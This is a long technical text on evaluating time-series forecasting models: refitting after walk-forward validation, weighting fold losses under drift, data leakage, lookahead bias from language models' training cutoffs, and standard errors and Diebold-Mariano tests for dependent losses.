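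A second alternative is to average the models from all the folds. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, does this for models that need fitting, so that the combined predictor has learned from every row without a refit. Averaging does not work for an expanding window, because none of the operator's five models has trained on the last 150 days. With blocked 5-fold, four of the five models would have trained on the newest 300 days.

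*Beyond IID* also notes that a refit leaves no held-out rows for early stopping, so the analyst has to carry over the number of training rounds from earlier fits. *Which Past Matters?* (2026), a study of stock forecasts, does this with two fits. The first stops after two passes through the data without an improvement in validation loss. The final model then starts from the same initial weights and trains on the permitted months, including those used for validation, for the number of passes that worked best in the first fit. That number ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 4, so a fixed default would often have been wrong.

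The study then scores each refitted model on the following month. This is the best answer to the objection that a refit is untested. Nested tuning does the same at every split, so it tests the refitting procedure, but not the particular model that goes live.

Two further checks can catch a bad final fit. The labels of the ten newest rows are still unknown, so neither the refitted model nor the last scored model has trained on them. The operator can compare the two models' predictions on those rows and look for a cause if they differ by much more than successive models did at earlier splits. The operator can also score both models as the labels arrive over the next ten days. Ten overlapping labels are too few to rank the models but enough to reveal a gross error.

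### How many of the newest rows selection needs

If a small validation set were enough to choose the settings, most of the newest rows could go into training. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko studied this by predicting weather, flight delays and cooking times. They restricted the training data to rows that differed more from the test period, for example only flights from March to December 2020 for a test in 2024. They then added 5,000 to 40,000 rows that resembled the test period and used them in two ways.

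An ordinary neural network used the newest rows only for tuning and for deciding when to stop training. It generally kept improving as the older training data grew, and the number of validation rows made little difference. A tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables, instead read the newest rows as examples alongside the old ones. This improved its predictions a lot, especially when it had few other rows, and the improvement grew with the number of new rows. But its loss on the test period still rose when more old data were added. Using the newest rows as examples therefore did not protect it from outdated data, whereas using them for tuning and stopping seems to have protected the ordinary network.

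The two models differ in more than how they use the rows, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each use. Rubachev and colleagues consider the best split between fitting and selection an open question. Their result on validation size also doesn't apply to daily records. The operator's 150 validation rows contain only 15 non-overlapping ten-day labels, so they hold far less information than even 5,000 separate deliveries. The operator therefore has little room to shrink the validation block, and refitting is the better way to use those rows for training.

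There is also no agreed protocol for temporal tabular data. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) notes this and reports its results under both the random split and Cai and Ye's split.

### How much weight recent scores deserve

A similar choice comes up after the tests, when the analyst has to combine the fold losses. Suppose the five test blocks give losses of 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.18 and 0.19, as shares of unexplained variance. The estimate of the next period's loss depends on how much weight the recent blocks get:

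| Weighting | Estimated loss | Noise relative to one block |
|---|---|---|
| All five blocks equally | 0.148 | 0.45 |
| Weight halves with each older block | 0.173 | 0.60 |
| Last two blocks | 0.185 | 0.71 |
| Last block only | 0.190 | 1.00 |

The last column is $\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}$, where $w_k$ is the weight of block $k$ and the weights sum to one. This formula assumes the block errors are independent and equally large. The same factor multiplies the noise term in Baranovski's bound for choosing between configurations.

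The best of these estimates depends on why the loss rose. If conditions changed permanently around day 1,200, only the last two blocks are relevant, and the next loss should be about 0.185. If the model is still getting worse, even 0.19 is too low, and a straight line fitted to the five losses would put the next one at about 0.21. If something temporary disturbed both blocks, the next loss may fall back towards 0.12, and relying on the last block would be *recency bias*, which means judging a predictor by recent data that is not representative.

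The season alone cannot explain the rise in loss. Block 4 runs from mid-April to mid-September and block 5 from mid-September to early February, so the loss was high in both warm and cold months. The same months a year earlier fall in blocks 1 to 3, where the losses were 0.12 to 0.13. This makes a lasting change more plausible.

A rise in loss does not affect the choice between two models if both get worse by the same amount, because every weighting of the blocks still ranks them the same way. The weights can affect the choice only when the gap between the models changes over time, so the difference in loss for each block is more useful than the two averages.

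The rolling-origin layout scores each model on all later data, so it gives recent blocks extra weight even if the analyst doesn't intend it. To isolate this effect, suppose that every model has the same loss on a given block. The five splits then average 0.148, 0.155, 0.167, 0.185 and 0.190. Their mean is 0.169, which is much closer to the estimate whose weights halve with each earlier block than to the plain average. An analyst who compares this 0.169 with a 0.148 from an ordinary expanding-window test might conclude that the model had got worse, when only the weights differ.

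The gap would probably be larger in practice because, as Schnaubelt points out, the layout also scores old models on new rows. This adds a training lag that the live model will not have.

Baranovski tested a half-life rule that an analyst can fix in advance. It halves a fold's weight each time the fold's age increases by the length of the training window. In the earnings data, the rule switched to the new best predictor in 1988, two years before equal weights did. With 100 or fewer workers per year, scoring on the last fold alone had three to four times the extra loss of the half-life rule, because one year of data was too noisy to rank the candidates. In the flight data, where changes did not last, equal weights did best with 250 or more flights per month, and at 250 the half-life rule had 2.4 times the extra loss of the best weighting. The half-life rule was never the worst of the three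 methods on either dataset.

Analysts have to fix the weights before anyone sees the losses, because Baranovski's bound assumes this and because choosing them afterwards is another way to tune on the test results. An analyst could otherwise report whichever of the simple average and the last block's loss looks better, and find a justification for either choice.

### Letting the data choose how far to look back

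Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, let the data decide how many recent periods to average. Their method estimates, for each possible look-back, how much the average suffers from noise and how much from outdated data. For a look-back of $k$ periods it works as follows:

1. Average the model's losses over the last $k$ periods to get $\hat\mu_k$.
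2. Estimate the noise $\hat\psi_k$ from the spread of the losses and the number of rows. It shrinks roughly with the square root of that number.
3. Estimate the bias by comparing $\hat\mu_k$ with the average of every shorter look-back $i$, and count only the part of the difference that noise cannot explain:

$$\hat\phi_k = \max_{i \leq k}\Big(|\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_i| - \hat\psi_k - \hat\psi_i\Big)_+$$

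4. Choose the $k$ for which $\hat\phi_k + \hat\psi_k$ is smallest, and report $\hat\mu_k$.

The subscript $+$ means that a negative value counts as zero. Shorter look-backs serve as the reference because they contain less outdated data. If the long average differs from a short one by more than their combined noise, the data distribution has probably changed during the longer look-back.

For the five losses above, suppose that the noise of one block is 0.01 and shrinks with the square root of the number of blocks:

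| Blocks included | Average loss | Noise | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.0071 | 0 | 0.0071 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.0058 | 0.0076 | 0.0133 |
| 4 | 0.155 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.148 | 0.0045 | 0.0275 | 0.0320 |

The method picks two blocks and gives 0.185. If the noise of one block were 0.02, it would pick three blocks and give 0.167, and at 0.04 it would use all five and give 0.148. The result depends heavily on the noise estimate. Han and colleagues assume independent rows, but the operator's overlapping labels violate this assumption. A formula for independent rows would underestimate the noise, and the method would then treat some of that noise as real change.

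They score one fixed model on several past periods, whereas the operator scores a different model on each walk-forward block. Differences in loss between blocks can therefore also come from the size or age of the training data.

### How far back the best look-back reaches

A simple case shows how the best look-back depends on the speed of drift. Suppose each period supplies one observation and the expected loss changes by at most $\Delta$ from one period to the next. The oldest of $k$ periods can then differ from the current one by at most $(k-1)\Delta$, and the noise is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the error is at most about

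$$(k-1)\Delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Setting the derivative $\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}k^{-3/2}$ to zero gives

$$k^* = \left(\frac{1}{2\Delta}\right)^{2/3}.$$

For $\Delta = 0.001$ the best look-back is about 63 periods, and for $\Delta = 0.008$ it is about 16. When drift is eight times as fast, the best look-back is about a quarter as long and the bound on the error roughly doubles, from 0.19 to 0.37.

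$\Delta$ is unknown in practice, but Han and colleagues proved that their method does not need it. With high probability, the method's error is at most three times the smallest sum of true bias and estimated noise across all look-backs. The guarantee is loose, but it holds for sudden breaks as well as slow drift.

Two models can be compared by applying the same steps to the difference between their losses, which cancels the noise the models share. A longer list of models goes through a knockout tournament, in which the better model of each pair advances. Eight candidates need seven comparisons, and each comparison can use a different look-back.

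### Where a fixed look-back did better

Han and colleagues tested the tournament on two real datasets and compared it with fixed look-backs of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods. The first task was to estimate the weekly share of machine-learning papers on arXiv that concern deep learning, over 200 weeks. The candidates were averages over training windows of different lengths. The second task was to predict the logarithm of apartment prices in Dubai from 211,432 sales over 192 months. The ten candidates paired each of two tree-based methods with each of five training windows.

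| Look-back for validation | Paper topics: extra error (×1,000) | Dubai prices: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The topic shares drifted slowly, and fixed look-backs of 64 and 256 weeks both beat the adaptive method. Dubai apartment prices changed more abruptly, and a fixed look-back of four months did slightly better than the adaptive method. But the best fixed look-back for one dataset did badly on the other. Compared with the adaptive method, a 64-month look-back raised the error on apartment prices by 28 percent, and a 4-week look-back nearly doubled the extra error on paper topics. A moderate fixed look-back of 16 periods matched the adaptive method on both datasets, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

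These experiments also avoid part of the conflict between training and validation. Each week or month contains many separate papers or sales, so Han and colleagues could split the newest period at random, using some rows for training and others for validation. For Dubai, they used 60 percent of each month's sales for training and 20 percent each for validation and testing. The operator can't split the newest data as easily, because there is only one row per day and neighbouring labels overlap.

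When there are many rows, using old validation data better can free more new data for training. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces the look-back with a wavelet method, which splits the sequence of monthly errors into changes at different time scales and filters out those that look like noise. On the Dubai sales, it improved most on the adaptive look-back when validation data were scarce. One of the two set-ups used only 1 percent of the data for validation and 79 percent for training.

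Equal weights, a half-life and an adaptive look-back all give no extra weight to the same season in earlier years. Han and colleagues leave seasonality for future work, since their look-back always starts from the present and cannot reach last winter without including last summer. Baranovski tried weighting the flight-delay folds by calendar month, which did no better than equal weights because a predictor that briefly beat its rivals rarely did so again in the same month a year later. Electricity demand has a much more regular yearly cycle, so the operator has more reason to compare a block with the same months of earlier years before concluding that a recent level of loss will persist.

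## Leaks that time-ordered splits do not stop

A walk-forward split controls which rows are used to fit the model and which to score it. Information about the test period can still reach the predictions through data preparation, later changes to the data, or a model pretrained elsewhere. Leakage in general is common in published work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted at least 294 affected papers across 17 fields.

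### Preparation that uses the whole record

An operator might remove slow growth by subtracting from each day's demand the average for its calendar year. On 1 March, that average includes the ten months still to come. If raw demand is also a feature, the model can recover the yearly average by subtraction. When demand has averaged 1,000 MW so far and the year's average is 1,030 MW, the remaining ten months must average 1,036 MW. Rescaling every day by one fixed mean and standard deviation does less harm. Ordinary linear regression gives the same predictions with or without this rescaling because its coefficients adjust, but penalised regression does not.

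Filling gaps can leak in the same way. If the reading for day 750 is missing and the operator replaces it with the average of days 749 and 751, the model's inputs at the first forecast origin include the next day's demand. Bose and Bouraoui (2026), in *Beyond Greenwashing*, forecast foreign investment in 147 countries from indicators with many gaps. They carried each country's last value forward and never filled a gap from a later report.

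Feature selection is the most dangerous of these steps because it uses the labels. Suppose the operator has 1,000 candidate features that are pure noise and keeps the one most correlated with demand over the whole record. The record holds 150 non-overlapping ten-day labels, so a noise feature's correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{150} = 0.08$, and the largest of 1,000 is typically about 3.4 times that, or 0.28. The selected feature shows this correlation in the test half of the record as well, because the test half helped to select it. If the operator had selected on the first 750 days only, the selected feature's correlation over those days would have been higher, at about 0.39, but its correlation in the test blocks would have averaged zero.

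To check all three steps for leaks, the operator deletes every row after a forecast origin from the raw files, reruns the whole preparation, and compares the features and the list of selected features with those from the full record. Any difference in the rows before the origin is a leak. This check misses leaks that survive the deletion, such as old values that someone later corrected.

Another check is to rerun the pipeline with scrambled labels. Neighbouring labels are dependent, so it is better to shift the whole label series by a random number of days, wrapping the end round to the start, than to shuffle single rows. The shift should not be close to a whole number of years, or real seasonal skill will remain. Everything from feature selection onwards must then run again. With the noise features, the rerun would again give a test correlation of about 0.28, which reveals the leak in the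 selection step. Scrambling the labels only after selecting features would miss this leak. Even when done correctly, the check would miss the leak from the yearly average, because shifting the labels removes that leak along with any real skill.

### Revised figures and missing entities

Data publishers often overwrite old values. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest on those databases would give a simulated trader in 2000 the corrected earnings.

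The remedy is to rebuild each feature from the data as they stood on the forecast date. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, did this for 258 monthly snapshots of the U.S. economy, using ALFRED, an archive of successive published versions of official statistics. Each snapshot contains only what the agencies had published by that month. Where no archive exists, the operator can start saving a daily copy of the meter data and later measure how much the readings change. The copies do not prevent leaks in data from before the copying began.

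Text is harder to date than numbers. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September 2024. They got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses four safeguards: a date limit in the search engine, a language model that checks each result for later information, date limits on data tools, and a block on the sites that publish the answers. These filters act on single pages, so they cannot correct a ranking influenced by later events. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only later. Discarding an updated page also removes its original version, so the forecaster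 may avoid evidence that might have misled it.

*Survivorship bias* arises when the data include only entities that survived. Suppose that 5 of 100 companies fail in a year and lose all their value, while the other 95 gain 8 percent. The average return is $0.95 \times 8 - 5 = 2.6$ percent, but a database of today's companies would show 8 percent. A minimum record length can have a similar effect. Bose and Bouraoui dropped countries with fewer than five continuous years of investment data, and a forecaster in the early years could not have known which countries would qualify. An analyst can check for this bias by rebuilding the list of entities at each origin and counting how many later disappear. A count of zero over many years is suspicious. The check cannot find entities that never entered any list.

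Survivorship bias can also leak answers when a test set includes only questions that have already resolved. One set that Paleka and colleagues examined contains only questions that had resolved by January 2024. One of them asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was "yes". Early resolution reveals the answers to at least 3.8 percent of the questions in that set and at least 10 percent in another.

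### Choices made with hindsight

Suppose the operator adds the number of heat pumps as a feature because everyone now knows that households switched to them around day 1,200. The feature's values may be correct for every date, but nobody on day 750 would have thought to include it. Deleting later rows does not remove this leak, because the operator chose the feature knowing what happened later.

Rules that leave little room for judgement reduce hindsight in design choices. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, included every city and currency on their source lists before seeing any result. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, fixed one of their checks in advance but list as a limitation that they chose their main accuracy measure after seeing how two others behaved. The operator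 can check which design choices were supported by evidence from before the first origin, then rerun the test without the others. The rise in loss shows roughly how much hindsight contributed, though it misses choices that nobody noticed making.

### Models that trained on the test period

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its *training cutoff* is the date of its newest text. If a bank tests a model with a 2024 cutoff on headlines from 2018 to 2022, the model has already trained on reports of what happened next. Splitting the bank's data by time and adding a gap between the training and test periods does not remove this leak, because the model's weights stay the same.

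A language model may remember the outcome it is asked to predict, as Gao, Jiang and Yan demonstrate with one stock in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025). On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded up roughly 318 percent. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A backtest that gives the model the Kodak headline may therefore measure memory instead of judgement.

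The earlier checks do not detect test-period outcomes that a pretrained model has memorized. Deleting later rows from the dataset does not change the pretrained weights. Scrambling the labels makes the memorized outcomes useless, so the score falls to chance and the pipeline appears to have no leak.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A model that relies on recall should get worse on events after its cutoff. The later events may also be harder or easier to predict, so the comparison needs a control, which is a forecaster whose information did not change at that date. With $L$ for the loss, the estimated effect of recall is

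$$\hat\lambda = \big(L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{model}} - \big(L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{control}}.$$

Two studies report enough to calculate it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 201 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and 276 that had resolved after the latest. The control is the site's human forecasters, using only predictions from the first two weeks of each question. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models and two smaller Qwen models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, half resolved by the end of 2024 and half from 30 June 2025. Both periods come after the Qwen models' cutoff, so those models can serve as the control. The loss is the Brier score,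 the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

| Model and control | Model before | Model after | Control before | Control after | $\hat\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: nine models, human forecasters | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.232 | 0.243 | +0.12 |
| Polymarket: Claude Opus 4.1, Qwen 32B | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.231 | 0.210 | −0.007 |
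| Polymarket: Claude Opus 4.1, Qwen 7B | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.264 | 0.234 | +0.002 |

On Metaculus, the models' lead over a constant forecast of 50 percent shrinks from 0.14 before the cutoff to 0.01 after it, although people found the questions almost equally hard in both periods. The Polymarket results show no sign of recall. The table uses only Opus 4.1 because the other three Claude models have stated or estimated cutoffs after 30 June 2025, so their "after" period includes events from before their cutoffs.

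The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Li, Wang and colleagues found a gap of 0.111 on geopolitics and only 0.010 on business figures, and suggest that heavily reported events leave a stronger trace. About half of the later Polymarket questions fall in a catch-all category and many others concern sports and cryptocurrency prices, and few people write about how such bets turned out.

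Li, Wang and colleagues also compared models on questions from the same dates. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is in September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff they put in January 2025 for this test, scored 0.136. On questions from after both cutoffs, the two models scored about the same, 0.21 and 0.23, so general ability does not explain the earlier gap.

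Training the same model several times with different cutoffs gives a better control, because every version faces the same events. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models, each on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024, and had them classify 61,290 company headlines as good or bad for the share price. A trading strategy based on the answers had a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 3.20 when the model from the year before scored each year's headlines, and 3.65 when the newest model scored all of them.

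That 14 percent increase is much smaller than the change in an audit that Jia cites, where trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62 percent after the cutoff. That fall also includes the effect of any change in the market, but the small models probably understate the leak. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the twelve models and ten similar ones on dated financial facts, and all of them scored close to chance on both sides of their cutoffs. Larger models reproduce far more such facts.

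### Instructions and hidden dates

An easier approach is to tell the model to ignore later events. Li, Wang and colleagues instructed their models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which closed 48 percent of the gap between the earlier and the later questions. Models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps than the others. Yet 98.8 percent of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so reading it is a poor check for leaks.

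Qian and colleagues tested an instruction to answer as of a past date on 2,226 facts, such as monthly inflation, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions. They scored answers against the values first published and left out numerical facts that repeating the previous month's value would get right. With GPT-5, the instruction cut the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge from 39 to 1 percent, but accuracy only fell from 76 to 75 percent. In a simulated backtest with such dates, GPT-5 was right 83 percent of the time up to its measured cutoff and 39 percent afterwards, where guessing would give about 27 percent.

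Removing the dates does not solve the problem either. *MemTrial* (2026) compares language models that divide money between types of asset with an equal split. It reports that, with the dates hidden, GPT-4.1-mini's risk-adjusted return beat the equal split's by 0.13 percentage points a month before the model's training cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points afterwards.

A model's general impression of a period can bias a backtest even if the model doesn't remember exact outcomes. Jia gave models economic data with false dates, and the forecasts of the most affected models followed the false dates. Labelling data from another time with a crisis month led to gloomier forecasts. Testing only for memory of specific outcomes can miss this leak.

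Gao and colleagues offer a way to measure how much recall affects a particular forecast. For each company and date, they ask for the outcome without any news and record $r$, the probability that the model gives to "up" or "down" instead of "unknown". With $f$ for the forecast made from the news, they then fit

$$y = a + b f + c r + d\,(f \times r) + \text{error}$$

to the outcomes $y$. A positive $d$ means the forecast works better where recall is stronger, which is a sign of contamination. In their test on share prices, raising $r$ by one standard deviation increased the effect of the forecast by about a third, and $d$ was indistinguishable from zero after the cutoff.

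### Where the cutoff really lies

All these comparisons need a training cutoff date, and the one the developer states is only a guide. Jia measured cutoffs for 15 models and found them up to eight months earlier than the stated ones. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on Qian and colleagues' facts fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. A real cutoff later than the stated one is more harmful. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, described a meeting of 15 November 2023 when a prompt told it that its cutoff was in November, although it may have guessed from earlier reports.

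The release date is a safer boundary because published weights cannot contain information about later events. Even this boundary fails if the developer adds news to the system prompt. Claude's system prompt reportedly mentioned the January 2025 U.S. presidential inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Testing a pretrained model only on data from after its release leaves less test data. If the operator adopts a model released on day 1,300, only the fifth test block, from day 1,351 on, lies entirely after the release. The operator can still use the first four blocks to see how the model's lead over a model trained from scratch changes at the release date. If the lead is 5 MW before day 1,300 and 1 MW afterwards, the leak probably accounts for about 4 MW, provided that the later period was not harder for the pretrained model for some other reason.

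### Pretrained forecasting models

Time-series foundation models train once on a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without refitting. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models and found that only 6 percent of 401 datasets had not been used to train any of them. The same electricity dataset can appear under several names, which makes it hard to check whether a model trained on it.

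They also describe an indirect leak, in which a model trained on German share prices through the COVID-19 crash can reproduce the shape of the crash in U.S. prices that were not in its training data. The operator's model would have the same leak if it trained on a neighbouring grid's demand over the same winter, because both grids had the same cold spells.

Yang and colleagues tried to measure the direct leak by comparing rain gauges in the training data of Chronos, a foundation model from Amazon, with nearby gauges outside it over the same years. The gauges in the training data were harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, they put the largest advantage from being in the training data that was consistent with their results at 5.2 percent of the model's loss, or 5.7 percent if nearby gauges count as related. The study could have reliably detected only a true advantage of 11.5 percent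 or more. In a separate experiment they added copies of series to the training data, and for most models the copies had a detectable effect only after between 8 and 80 exposures, whereas Chronos had been trained on each day of the rain records about once.

Rainfall recorded after the models' release was easier to forecast than the older data, so simply comparing accuracy before and after the release would have hidden a leak.

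Moghadasi and Ghaderi prevented recall of the test data by forecasting from 1 January 2026, after the release of every model they tested. Pretrained models ranked first on five of seven groups of series. A classical method ranked first on Danish electricity, though several pretrained models were statistically tied with it. The largest gain, 28 percent over the best classical method, was on Wikipedia page visits, which make up most of the training data of Google's TimesFM. TimesFM's lead over Chronos was also much larger there than elsewhere.

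A model's familiarity with a type of data isn't a leak for an operator whose own series is of that type, since the live model will have it too. But it makes good results on Wikipedia visits weak evidence about electricity demand.

### Scoring data that do not yet exist

A live forward test removes every leak in this section from the scored period. The operator first fixes the model version, code, features, refit schedule and scoring rule, and stores a dated copy where nobody can alter it. The operator then saves a forecast each evening and scores it ten days later. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for U.S. economic indicators, collecting language models' forecasts before the official releases.

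Freezing should cover the whole procedure, including planned refits, because a model that is never refit would become outdated in a way that the live one will not. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the operator also needs to fix its exact version and settings. Jia found that running the same weights at a different numerical precision could change the audit's results.

The forward test is slow. In 150 days the operator collects only 15 non-overlapping labels, all from one stretch of weather. Starting several forward tests and reporting the best one also reintroduces selection by luck, so the stored copy should list every model in the test. The result applies only to the frozen procedure. If the operator changes the features after a bad month, the days already scored become validation data, and the test has to start again.

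## How much the fold results prove

Suppose the flexible model's average loss over the five test blocks is 0.130, measured as the unexplained share of variance. Different weather over the same 750 days would have given a different average. The operator needs to know how much the average could vary before choosing a model or promising a level of accuracy.

### The standard error of an average of dependent losses

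Let the loss on each test day have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho(d)$ be the correlation between losses $d$ days apart. The variance of the average over $n$ days is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of days, divided by $n^2$. There are $n-d$ pairs of days at distance $d$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\ell) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right)\rho(d)\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{d\geq 1}\rho(d)\right].$$

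The approximation holds when the correlations decay to near zero over a span much shorter than $n$. The *long-run variance* is $\sigma^2$ times the last bracket, and the bracket equals 1 for independent losses.

Two ten-day labels $d$ days apart share $10-d$ days. If the daily values are independent, the correlation between the labels is $(10-d)/10$. If the losses inherit this correlation, the bracket is

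$$1 + 2\,(0.9 + 0.8 + \dots + 0.1) = 10,$$

so the 750 test days carry about as much information as 75 independent ones.

When prediction errors are roughly normal, the standard deviation of the squared error is $\sqrt 2$ times its mean, which gives a standard deviation of 0.184 here. The standard error of the average loss is then $0.184/\sqrt{75} = 0.021$, and a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.17. Treating the days as independent would give a standard error of 0.007, a third of the correct value.

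The factor of 10 is itself approximate. For normal errors with correlation $\rho$, the squared errors have correlation $\rho^2$, which lowers the factor to 6.7 and raises the effective sample to 112 days. Anything the model misses for weeks at a time, such as a change in heating habits, pushes the factor back up. The operator should therefore estimate it from the losses, usually with the Newey–West formula

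$$\hat\sigma^2_\infty = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{j}{L+1}\right)\hat\gamma_j,$$

where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the estimated covariance of losses $j$ days apart and $L$ is the *bandwidth*. The declining weights keep the estimate from turning negative, but they also shrink real correlations. A bandwidth of 9 looks natural for ten-day labels, yet with the overlap pattern above it would give a factor of 6.7 instead of 10. A bandwidth of 30 would give 8.9, at the price of a noisier estimate.

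The formula requires losses whose behaviour does not change over time. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* notes that, on stationary data, a rolling window of fixed length meets this condition exactly and an expanding window meets it approximately. Testing in time order also gives a guarantee that holds under drift. The difference between each loss and its expected value, given everything known at the time of the forecast, averages to zero because no model has trained on later rows. Differences ten or more days apart are also uncorrelated, so standard bounds for sums of unpredictable steps apply to every tenth forecast. The resulting interval covers the average expected loss on the tested days, which may differ from the loss in the next period.

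### Why the spread of five folds is a poor substitute

Many analysts skip this calculation and divide the standard deviation of the fold losses by the square root of the number of folds. For the block losses of 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.18 and 0.19 from an earlier example, that gives $0.034/\sqrt 5 = 0.015$.

The shortcut treats the five losses as independent measurements of one quantity. With an expanding window, all five models train on the first 741 rows. If those rows include faulty data, every model learns from it, and the spread between folds will not show the effect. The blocks also differ in season and training size. More training data alone lowers the flexible model's loss from 0.140 on the first block to 0.122 on the last.

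Five values are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Even for independent normal draws, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

A single 150-day block holds only about 15 independent labels, so the standard error of its result is near 0.05. The rise from 0.12 to 0.19 is about one standard error of the difference between two blocks. The operator can neither establish nor rule out drift on this evidence.

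The spread between stretches of data gives a usable standard error when there are many stretches, each several times longer than the period over which losses depend on each other. The operator can cut the 750 losses into 25 stretches of 30 days, average each one, and divide the standard deviation of the 25 averages by 5. With the overlap pattern above, the resulting standard error would be about 5 percent too small. This only regroups the existing losses, so it needs no extra fits.

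### Comparing two predictors on the same days

As Wager's simulations showed, the difference between two predictors is easier to measure than either loss. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the usual test in 1995. It takes the daily difference $d_t = \ell_{A,t} - \ell_{B,t}$ and divides its average by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\infty}/n}},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_\infty$ is now the long-run variance of the differences. If the two predictors have equal expected loss, $DM$ is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond $\pm 1.96$ is significant at the 5 percent level.

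In the earlier table, the flexible model averaged 0.1298 and the simple one 0.1249. If the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.06, their average has a standard error of $0.06/\sqrt{75} = 0.0069$, and the statistic is $0.0049/0.0069 = 0.7$. Scoring the models on separate sets of days would have given a standard error of 0.030. Even with pairing, the operator would need about 580 test days, or 19 months, for a difference of this size to typically reach 1.96.

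Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a small-sample correction for forecasts $h$ steps ahead. According to the documentation of Aptech, a maker of econometric software, it multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/n}{n}}.$$

With $h = 10$ this is 0.99 for 750 days and 0.94 for a single block.

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) writes that the Diebold-Mariano test assumes only that the mean, variance and autocovariances of the loss differences stay constant over time. This can hold even when the losses themselves change, because a hard winter that raises both predictors' losses equally leaves their difference unchanged. He recommends plotting the differences and checking them for trends and breaks.

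One assumption turns out to be too few when a model trains only once. In simulations of Giacomini and White's tests, Michael McCracken (2019) compared a forecast of zero with the mean of 75 training rows, and set up the data so that the two methods were equally accurate on average. A test at the 5 percent level should then reject in 5 percent of cases:

| Test rows | Mean estimated once | Mean re-estimated on a rolling window |
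|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 8% |
| 75 | 13% | 6% |
| 175 | 19% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 3% |

A model fitted once carries the same estimation error through every test day, so its loss differences stay correlated however far apart the days are. Adding test days therefore gives a better estimate of how good that one fit is, but little information about how the method would do with other training data. Testing the loss differences still makes sense if the question is which of two already fitted models is better.

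The operator's 150-day refit schedule falls between the two columns. Each fit's error lasts for a whole block, and a bandwidth of 9 would miss this dependence. Refitting every month shortens it.

### Which test suits models that keep refitting

Giacomini and White test the whole forecasting method, including the estimation procedure and the training window, and allow the data to drift. Their proof requires a training window of limited length, so it covers rolling windows but not expanding ones. However, McCracken showed that a rolling window can make loss differences correlated at lags up to one row less than the window's length, even for one-step forecasts. With a 750-day window, the correlation can span the whole test period, and no bandwidth can capture it reliably.

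Diebold argues that with an expanding window, the loss differences change as the parameter estimates settle down, but perhaps by little enough that the ordinary test is a good approximation. This is less reassuring for the operator, whose training set nearly doubles between the first block and the live model. Clark and McCracken published a test in 2015 that allows for both kinds of window.

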